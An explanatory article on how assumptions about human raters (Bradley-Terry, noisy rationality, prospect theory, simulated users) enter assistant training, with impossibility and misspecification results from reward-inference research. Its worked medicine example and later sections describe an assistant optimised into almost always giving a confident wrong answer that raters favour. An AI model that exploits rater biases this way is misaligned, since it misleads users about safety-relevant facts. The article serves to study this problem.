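# Building assumptions about human cognition into the training objective of AI assistants

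## Where a model of the user enters the training of an assistant

An AI assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to answer people's requests. Much of that training relies on human judgement, real or simulated. Paid workers compare pairs of answers, customers press a thumbs-up button, or a program plays the customer and reacts to what the assistant writes. This feedback differs from the developer's aim, which is roughly for the assistant to help people with what they are trying to do, so some rule has to connect the two. The human model of a training setup is the part that specifies how a person with given goals would judge, choose or respond. It can be a theory from psychology, a one-line formula that came with the software, or a second language model instructed to behave like a customer.

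Raters are the people whose judgements serve as training data, and users are the people the assistant serves. Training pushes the assistant hard towards whatever its objective rewards, so if the objective assumes a person unlike the real raters or users, the assistant becomes good at pleasing that assumed person. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification.

### From text predictor to assistant

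Developers start with pretraining, in which a network reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, puts it this way: "A base model does not answer you." The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, named George W. Bush and went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, named the president, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

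Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses. In preference tuning, it learns from people's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, for instance whether code passes its tests. Such a check requires no assumption about how people judge, so the model of the user enters mainly through preference tuning. Developers now combine all three methods over many rounds. The published recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

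The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for fine-tuning GPT-3 and then ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single score for an answer instead of predicting the next word. The assistant then answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated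 preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

In symbols, the reinforcement learning step looks for the policy π (the rule by which the assistant picks its answers) that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and π_ref the assistant as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and the weight τ sets the price of moving. (Most papers write β for this weight, but β also names a different quantity in the human model.) The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was fitted on, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, and a policy free to wander would leave that region.

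### What the Bradley-Terry formula claims about people

Raters supply choices, while training needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If the two rewards are equal, the rater picks each answer half the time. With a difference of 1, the rater picks the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, 88% of the time. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer has the higher score and larger when it has the lower score.

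The Bradley-Terry formula predates language models by decades. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces it to discrete-choice theory, which researchers first applied to how people distinguish perceptual stimuli and choose between means of urban transport. In that theory, each option has a fixed worth r, but a person perceives r plus a random error and takes whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly.

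This derivation assumes that a single number captures the worth of each answer to a given prompt, and that only the difference between two answers' numbers affects the choice. It also assumes that raters make mistakes but don't systematically favor long, flattering or confident answers. Under these assumptions, whichever answer wins more than half of a large number of comparisons must be the better one. Economists and roboticists call this model of choice noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. Choosing a version of it for real raters is a separate topic.

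Many versions add a rationality parameter β, so that the probability becomes σ(β(r₁ − r₂)). A large β describes a rater who almost always picks the higher reward, and β = 0 describes one who chooses at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the common practice is to leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. It adds that β cannot be estimated from comparisons alone, so researchers have to calibrate it on a task where the true reward is already known.

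Comparisons also do not fix the zero point of the scores. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so many different rewards fit the data equally well. This is harmless because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, rewards that differ only by such a constant lead to the same best policy.

### Direct methods keep the claim

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, collapses the two steps into one. They start from a known result: the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has the form

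π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the assistant's own probabilities for the chosen and the rejected answer, relative to where it started:

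−log σ(τ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − τ log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

Developers can minimise the DPO loss like any supervised loss, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. But the loss still contains σ of a reward difference, so DPO rests on the same assumptions about raters as RLHF, namely that their errors have no systematic direction and that the majority is right. These assumptions are just less obvious in DPO.

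### When an assumption counts as a strong prior

A strong prior is an assumption about people that the designer fixes before training and that the training data can barely change. In statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over unknown quantities, which data then update. Here the term also covers any other fixed assumption about people, including one built into the shape of a loss function or the instructions for a program that plays the user.

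The Bradley-Terry model looks modest, but it is a strong prior in this sense. Fitting it to data can change the rewards freely, but no number of ordinary comparisons will change the logistic curve, the constant β or the assumption that errors have no systematic direction, because the fitting procedure has no parameters that could correct them. *Optimal Behavior Prior*, a paper on AI agents that collaborate with people, also assumes that people generally act closer to optimal than to random. However, it then trains its human models on real human data, so the finished models can reflect behaviour that departs from the optimum. The assumption is a starting point, used mainly to reduce the amount of human data required.

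The strength of an assumption, in this sense, does not depend on how elaborate or accurate it is. A one-line formula can be a stronger prior than a detailed psychological theory whose parameters are estimated from the data.

### Three places for a human model

The most familiar use of a model of the user in training is to interpret feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of behaviour can be treated as choices that give evidence about a hidden reward. A person makes such a choice, often without meaning to, by demonstrating a task, comparing two outcomes, pushing a robot's arm away or switching the robot off. The human model specifies how the reward produces the choice, and training uses it to infer the reward from the choice. The assistant learns to maximise this inferred reward, which may differ from what raters said they liked.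 A good model of human errors lets training correct for them, so the assistant can be better than its ratings, but errors that the model misrepresents pass into the reward. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made this last point in a talk, saying that considering a full range of possible rewards protects against some accidental correlations, but that systematically biased feedback will still produce a wrong reward (Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*).

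A designer can instead write the human model into the loss. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *KTO* using prospect theory, a behavioural economics account of how people perceive gains, losses and odds. Their method directly maximises the utility that a typical person would perceive in an answer, rather than trying to explain a set of preferences, and it needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. They also proved that DPO and the clipped objective common in reinforcement learning already imply a value function of this general kind, so some developers have been using one without having chosen it. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) extended the idea in *Humanline* to the way people misjudge probabilities. An assistant trained this way maximises value as people perceive it, including the distortions in their perception.

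The human model can also serve as the training environment by playing the user. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that ordinary RLHF discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions or hedging, because it rewards single replies that raters score highly. A clarifying question is useful only if someone answers it, and in *CollabLLM* (2025) a language model does this. For each candidate reply, the system simulates how the conversation might continue and rewards the reply by its estimated long-term benefit. The assistant therefore maximises the estimated value of whole conversations to a simulated user. Estimating that value also requires a human model. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), most simulators learn only to produce a user's words, so a separate judge model has to guess how satisfied the user would be.

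A simulated user also determines which situations the assistant encounters in training. If it never simulates impatience or a change of mind, the assistant gets no practice responding to them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that one assistant earned higher rewards from its simulated user after training but was no more popular with real people than before.

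One training run can contain models of humans in all of these places: a simulated user that talks with the assistant, a Bradley-Terry reward model that scores the conversation, and a loss that implies a theory of human perception. Their assumptions can differ. For example, a preference for confident answers is an error to correct for when interpreting feedback, part of the target in the loss, and a habit to reproduce in a simulated user.

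### Seventy per cent for the wrong answer

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is correct and hedged: probably not, but it depends on the dose, so ask a pharmacist. Answer B is confident and wrong. Suppose also that raters who cannot easily check the facts prefer B in 70% of comparisons. That figure is invented but plausible, since Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people favour assertiveness over factuality because factuality is hard to judge without outside help. The experiments in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used simulated feedback with a stronger preference, favouring the biased answer three to one.

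Under the Bradley-Terry model with rationality parameter β, the log-odds of the choice equal β times the reward gap. The gap in favour of B is therefore

r_B − r_A = ln(0.7/0.3) / β,

which is 0.85 when β = 1. Now suppose that the designer assumes raters add a bonus b to the log-odds of any answer with a confident tone, and that this bonus has nothing to do with the answer's worth. The gap becomes (0.85 − b)/β. With b = 1.2 and β = 1 it is −0.35, and the correct answer has the higher reward.

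The closed-form policy behind DPO shows how each reading affects the assistant. The results below assume that the assistant starts equally likely to give either answer and that τ is 0.1.

| Assumption about raters | Inferred gap in favour of B | How often the trained assistant gives B rather than A |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no bonus for tone | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| β = 0.5, no bonus for tone | 1.69 | over 99.99% |
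| β = 1, tone adds 1.2 | −0.35 | 2.9% |
| β = 0.5, tone adds 1.2 | −0.71 | 0.09% |

An assistant that copied the raters' choices would give the wrong answer, B, 70% of the time. Optimisation makes it give that answer almost every time. Halving β, which means assuming that raters are less reliable, doubles the inferred reward gap, since noisier raters who still choose B 70% of the time must be responding to a larger difference. With τ fixed, the assistant then chooses B even more often. Horter and colleagues trace the problem to the use of a single fixed β, which treats every departure from the true reward as uniform random noise. The sign of the gap can change only if the model assumes that raters err in a particular direction.

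When the loss includes the human model, a designer who wants to match perception has no reason to subtract the 1.2. If confidence raises the value that people perceive in an answer, it also raises the objective, and B scores higher. Training with a simulated user could favor either answer. The user will reward B if it thanks the assistant and leaves, but will reward A if it takes the medicines and comes back ill, provided that the score covers the later turns.

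Both interpretations of the raters' choices predict the 70% exactly, so more comparisons of A with B cannot show which is right. A designer could collect pairs that differ only in tone and measure how strongly confidence attracts raters. The designer would still have to assume either that this attraction is an error to remove or that people want confidence from an assistant.

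## Why an assumption about people is unavoidable, and how wrong it may be

In the example of the two medicines, more comparisons could not show whether the raters valued the confident answer or were misled by its tone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) contains a proof that this problem is general. The proof concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what someone wants from what that person does. The argument also applies to ratings, since picking an answer is something a person does.

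A designer therefore has to assume something about people, and the assumption will be somewhat wrong. Some kinds of mistake distort the inferred reward much more than others.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

The argument splits a person into a reward and a planner. The reward R is what the person wants, written as a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation. The planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including knowledge, skill, habits and biases. A planner takes a reward and returns a policy, so a pair (p, R) explains the behaviour of a person with policy π if p(R) = π. The planner is a human model in the sense used here, and noisy rationality is one planner among many.

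Armstrong and Mindermann then give the observer every advantage. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. Even so, every reward remains possible. For any policy π and any reward R, some planner turns R into π. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward is a sum over planners,

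P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p),

and this sum has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no collection of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

Researchers can remain unsure how irrational a person is no matter how many environments they watch that person in. The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. The unknown zero point of the rewards is harmless, and researchers can resolve some of the others by watching an optimal person in many different environments.

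All four pairs in this table predict the choice of a rater who always picks the confident, wrong answer B over the correct, hedged answer A.

| Planner | Reward of A | Reward of B | Answer the assistant should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks B whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: picks the higher reward | 0 | 1 | B |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lower reward | 0 | −1 | A |
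| Wants correct answers but trusts a confident tone | 1 | 0 | A |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, because anyone can construct them mechanically from any behaviour. The indifferent planner has the whole policy built in, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner comes with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which makes the person look perfectly rational. The anti-greedy pair flips the sign of both parts, which makes the person look as if they reliably do what they want least. In this example it leads to the right advice, but only by accident. If the same rater prefers a correct answer to a wrong one written in the same tone, the anti-greedy reading implies the rater wants the wrong one.

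An assistant that knows nothing about the planner can do very badly. The regret of a policy is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved for agents with a corrupted reward signal:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

The left side is the worst regret the assistant's policy π could have under any reward. The right side is half the worst regret any policy could have under any reward. With two answers and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant has this regret if it always gives an answer worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant that gives B with probability q has a regret of 2q if A is the good answer and 2(1 − q) if B is. It can minimize its worst regret by choosing between them with equal probability, which limits the regret to 1, half the maximum.

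### A preference for simple explanations does not help

Few people would take the anti-greedy planner seriously. When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and machine learning theorists use the same preference to avoid many similar impossibility results. To check whether this works here, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the Kolmogorov complexity of a planner-reward pair, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

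Running the planner p on the reward R produces the person's policy, so no pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs add only a short instruction to the policy, such as "ignore the reward" or "give 1 for this action, 0 for the rest, and take the maximum", so they are close to the simplest explanations available. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite goals and plans in reverse. The counterpart is only two minus signs longer, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact negation.

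This result depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code, so the proof covers only languages in which operations like flipping a sign or taking a maximum are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also make the stronger conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a realistic planner needs a great deal of detail. For instance, it must specify how strongly an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and individuals sometimes contradict their own earlier answers. The argument is plausible, but the impossibility result doesn't need it, because if the sensible pair were only as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity still would not single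 it out.

Other measures of complexity do no better. The indifferent pair is still simple when a program's running time is counted. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs, but one can construct new pairs that split the complexity in any required proportion.

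### Fixing the goal by experiment

People constantly infer one another's goals, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

One such assumption would let an observer examine how a person reached a decision. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the card odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and trust his confident manner, which suggests that he will. Both explanations fit the call, even though the goals are opposites. An observer who could see whether Alice's reasoning relied on the card odds or on Bob's manner could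 tell which goal she had, but would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards and which represent Bob.

Psychologists more often fix the goal themselves. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) reanalysed data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which 60 people moved through small grids and earned a bonus of two cents per point. The experimenters had set the value of each tile, so they knew the reward and could estimate the planner from the behaviour they saw. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends the same approach as a pragmatic response to the impossibility results. Researchers collect behaviour on tasks with known rewards, then either fit a human model to it or train a system to map behaviour directly to rewards.

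The normative assumption comes from the payment. This approach works if participants want the two cents more than they want to finish early, and if people plan the same way on tasks where nobody can set the goal. The equivalent for an assistant would be to pay raters for accuracy on questions with checkable answers, then assume they make the same errors on questions without checkable answers. That assumption seems reasonable for an error such as skimming long answers, but it is much harder to defend for matters of taste, where there is no known reward.

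Some experiments need only a weaker assumption about people. In one study of anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The researchers assumed only that the digits were unrelated to how much each person valued the goods. They did not know those values. Comparing answers that differ only in tone relies on the same kind of assumption.

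A designer can also keep the assumed model and try to make raters' preferences fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) does this, for example, by training people or changing the question they answer. If this works, the model becomes more accurate, but the designer still has to decide whether the assistant should serve the new preferences.

### When small errors stay small

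*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems, one alarming and one reassuring, about how much an imperfect human model distorts the inferred reward. Both concern a learner that observes a person's actions and picks the reward parameters θ̃ that make those actions most probable under an assumed policy π̃. The person actually follows a policy π*, and the true parameters are θ*.

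The alarming result, their Theorem 2, applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. Take any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance ε, however small. Then there is a possible person whose policy stays within ε of the assumed one, measured by KL divergence, in every situation and for every reward. The observed actions are the ones this person was most likely to take. Yet the inferred reward is badly wrong:

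‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ · (the largest squared distance between any two possible values of θ).

The construction places the person's error at the action the learner observes. Suppose actions run from 0 to 1 and θ specifies whether low or high actions give higher reward. The person behaves as assumed, except that when θ is close to 0, they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around the action 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's policy hardly differs overall from the assumed one. But if the learner observes only the action 1, it infers that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

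Theorem 3 rules it out by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave. This means that the log-probability of each action, seen as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Under this condition,

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E_{s∼w*}[KL(π*(·|s; θ*) ‖ π̃(·|s; θ*))].

The left side is the squared error in the reward parameters, averaged over the datasets the person might produce. On the right, the KL divergence measures how far the assumed action probabilities are from the real ones in situation s, given the true reward. The average is over w*, the situations the person actually gets into, so errors about situations that never arise don't affect the bound. A large c means that behaviour responds sharply to the reward, which makes the bound tighter. Halving the human model's average divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

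Hong and colleagues' intuition for log-concavity is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. They also found a simple exception, a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best for low and high values of θ but not for values in between.

For the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of σ(r₁ − r₂) curves downwards, but its curvature shrinks as the reward gap grows, from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to less than 0.007 at a gap of 5. If gaps can be that large, 2/c is already about 300, and the theorem guarantees little about comparisons that one answer nearly always wins.

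Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three small grids, which had a goal worth 3 points, a nearer waypoint worth 1, lava along the way, and a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. The simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards, while the learner assumed they were noisily rational. The team also used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, with the pad's position as the unknown reward. The simulated players misjudged the engine or were still learning to fly. In all these tests, small divergences in behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward.

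They then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this human policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the "human" was one policy fitted to ten people's pooled games. A reward model for an assistant has to estimate far more than one number, using judgments from raters who differ.

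People who are still learning create another difficulty, because the way they choose actions to pursue their goals changes while the AI observes them. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal people assumed that their policy stayed fixed. The paper studies how to infer the reward without that assumption.

### Which errors noisy rationality tolerates

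*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors in a model of human behavior are tolerable given unlimited data. Under its strictest definition, an error is tolerable if the learned reward is certain to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

A model of perfect optimality tolerates no error of any kind, even if only the best policies must come out right. For example, the raters chose B over A in 70% of comparisons. A perfectly rational rater would choose A sometimes and B other times only if they were equally good, so this model implies a tie. Under noisy rationality, the same data are evidence that B is somewhat better.

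Under noisy rationality, a wrong value of β doesn't change the order of the rewards, because β multiplies every reward gap and an error stretches or shrinks them all by the same factor. This may not hold if β varies from one comparison to the next. The size of the gaps also still affects training, as the medicine example showed.

Under the weaker standard, the assumption of noisy rationality can be much further from the truth. The person only has to take every action occasionally and the best action most often. If A is the better answer, the raters in the medicine example fail this condition because they choose A least often.

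Noisy rationality tolerates no error in the discount factor γ, which specifies how much a reward loses in value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of an immediate one. The reason is a transformation called potential shaping, which changes a reward function to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the situations before and after action a, and Φ can be any function of the situation. Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps and corrects for the delay, so a person with discount factor γ behaves exactly as before. The correction works only for that γ.

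Suppose a person can go straight to a destination, which gives a reward of 0, or take a detour that gives a reward of a on the first step and b on the second. The detour is worth a + γb, where γ is the person's discount factor. Their γ is 0.9, and their choices show that the detour is worth 1 to them. The designer wrongly assumes γ = 0.95 and looks for rewards with a + 0.95b = 1. Two solutions are a = 1, b = 0 and a = −94, b = 100. The designer cannot tell these apart, since potential shaping with γ = 0.95 turns one into the other. But with the person's own γ, the second solution makes the detour worth −94 + 90 = −4, so it wrongly implies that the person prefers the direct route.

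*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor γ does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2023 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. However small the error in γ, there is no guarantee that the distance is below 0.5, the value for unrelated rewards. In the detour example, if the designer assumes γ = 0.901, the rewards a = −1801 and b = 2000 still fit the behaviour, but with the correct γ = 0.9 they make the detour worth −1. A smaller error in γ can have the same effect if the rewards are larger. The paper also proves a similar result for a person who has slightly wrong beliefs about the effects of actions.

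Hong and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about discounting. They bounded the divergence in behaviour by

2|A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, γ̃ the assumed discount factor and γ* the person's. This shrinks to zero along with the error in γ, though it can be very loose. For two actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, it comes to 40.

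Hong and colleagues reach different conclusions from Skalse and Abate mainly because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume bounded rewards and data that fit only one reward, which excludes pairs such as (1, 0) and (−94, 100). Skalse and Abate allow every reward and look at the worst case. They also criticise the use of squared distance between parameters, because a very small reward and its negative are close together by that measure but lead to opposite behaviour. They agree that restricting the possible rewards could remove the bad cases, as long as the true reward is still in the restricted set. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore needs assumptions about what people want as well as about how they choose.

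Discounting hardly matters when a rater compares two finished answers. It becomes important when the reward covers several turns of a conversation or consequences that arrive later.

More realistic human models can reduce these errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to include risk aversion and hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people are especially impatient about short delays. One study it cites, by Chan and colleagues, found that wrong models can cause large reward errors and that better models reduce them. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the human model from data, but met considerable practical difficulties.

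### Treating people as teachers

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently. Milli and Dragan describe a robot that is allowed on the pavement and has to learn whether it is also allowed on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes any shortest path, over grass or pavement, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When someone stays on the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic treats this as strong evidence that grass is forbidden, and a robot that assumes the person is literal treats it as weaker evidence.

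Either robot may be wrong about the person. Write H₀ for a literal person and H₁ for a pedagogic one, R₀ for a robot that expects literal behaviour and R₁ for one that expects teaching, and U for how well the two do together. Milli and Dragan proved that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from a definition. R₁ is the best partner for a teacher, so it does at least as well with one as R₀ does. A teacher does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person would. R₀ is the best partner for a literal person, so it does at least as well with one as R₁ does. So mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better, and usually worse, than mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

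They tested this on data from the paid grid experiment. Each grid had a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points. Others were told that another person would learn from their path, and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. The robot had to guess from each path which of the eight reward functions applied.

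As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the robot that expected teaching even when people were trying to teach. The robot that expected teaching had been more accurate with simulated teachers, so real teachers must differ from the model.

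Part of the explanation is that many of the participants who had been asked to teach were not teaching much. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of them, whereas the literal model was the better description of 89.7% of the literal group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of teachers and literal people, the accuracy of the pedagogic robot, which expected teaching, fell to 90%, while the literal robot was hardly affected. At 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

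A model of the human teachers that predicted their behaviour much better did not make the robot more accurate. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example of two possible goals, three signals and nine observations. One model gives the observed signals four times the probability that the other does, but after applying Bayes' rule it gives the true goals a lower probability, 0.125 against 0.148. Its advantage comes from a signal that only one goal produces, which both models interpret correctly, and it does worse on the ambiguous signal. A designer who chooses a human model by how well it predicts ratings may therefore end up with a worse reward.

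### Options the person never considered

Even a correct account of someone's goals and habits can mislead if the learner is wrong about the available options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they noticed. Under noisy rationality, the probability of choosing c from a set of options C is

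P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ_{c′∈C} exp(β r_θ(c′)).

If C contains only the flashy pack, this probability is 1 whatever the shopper wants, so the purchase gives no information about their preferences. A robot that wrongly assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in grids where paths could cross lava or end at a goal. For every type of error they tried, the median regret was zero, so the robot usually behaved as well as it would have with the correct set of options. Assuming too many options and assuming too few even cancelled out on average, as long as the best option was in both sets. The worst results came when the person did not have the best option, the robot assumed they did, and the person had other options that were missing from the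 robot's set. Regret could then be ten times the highest value found for milder errors, and in the extreme case the robot learned the opposite of the true reward.

Ordinary habits can cause this kind of error. In one test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because "goal" suggests an end point. That ruled out a path that avoided the lava, so the person demonstrated a long path through some of it. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the safe path, so it inferred a badly wrong reward.

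A robot can detect that it was wrong about a person's options if the person chooses something it thought impossible, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe default. Otherwise, the robot can't detect the error from the choice alone. Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations here because both answers are on the rater's screen. But a rater who reads only the first paragraph of each answer is comparing those paragraphs rather than the full answers.

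### Preference data and language models

Most of these results concern learning from demonstrations in small artificial worlds. The impossibility argument applies directly to ratings, but the error bounds have to be derived again. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives them for a learner that cannot observe everything and has to form beliefs about what happened. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to features of those beliefs, and shows that errors in the learner's beliefs, not the rater's, add a separate term to the error in the reward. More comparisons reduce the statistical error, but this term shrinks only if the learner's beliefs improve.

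Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that many RLHF algorithms are highly sensitive to a wrong preference model. With enough data, their method gives the right result if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. This is useful because the reference policy is usually a model the developer already has. However, a preference model can correctly predict what raters choose without explaining why.

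In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat why people prefer an answer as a causal question. A reward model can credit the wrong feature of an answer, or confuse the answer's quality with a trait of the people who asked for it. For example, if beginners ask different questions from experts and also prefer longer answers, the data may not show whether length suits the question or the person. They recommend targeted interventions because passively collected preferences have inherent limits. This is similar to the psychologists' solution of controlling part of the situation.

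The harm from a wrong human model also depends on how hard training optimises the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that raters happened to favour. As the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens, the spurious feature can become the main influence on the model's answers. In a simple example with two possible outputs, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the training data. A designer who doubts the human model can therefore limit the harm by keeping the penalty high, but this also reduces the improvement where the human model is right.

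## Choosing how to read raters' preferences

Keeping the penalty high limits the damage from a wrong human model but does not correct it. A designer can also look for a better explanation of raters' choices. The usual starting point is noisy rationality with a single β.

### One β for every rater

A fixed β treats every error as random and assumes that, for a given reward gap, errors are equally common for all raters and all kinds of answer. A specialist who checks each claim gets the same β as a hurried rater who skims.

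This can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose three answers to a prompt are worth 2, 1 and 0. The best answer is technical and hard to judge, so raters compare it with the worst at β = 0.5 and prefer it 73% of the time. The middle answer is easy to judge, so they compare it with the worst at β = 2 and prefer it 88% of the time. If nobody compares the top two directly, a reward model with β = 1 throughout scores the technical answer 1 point above the worst and the middle answer 2 points above the worst.

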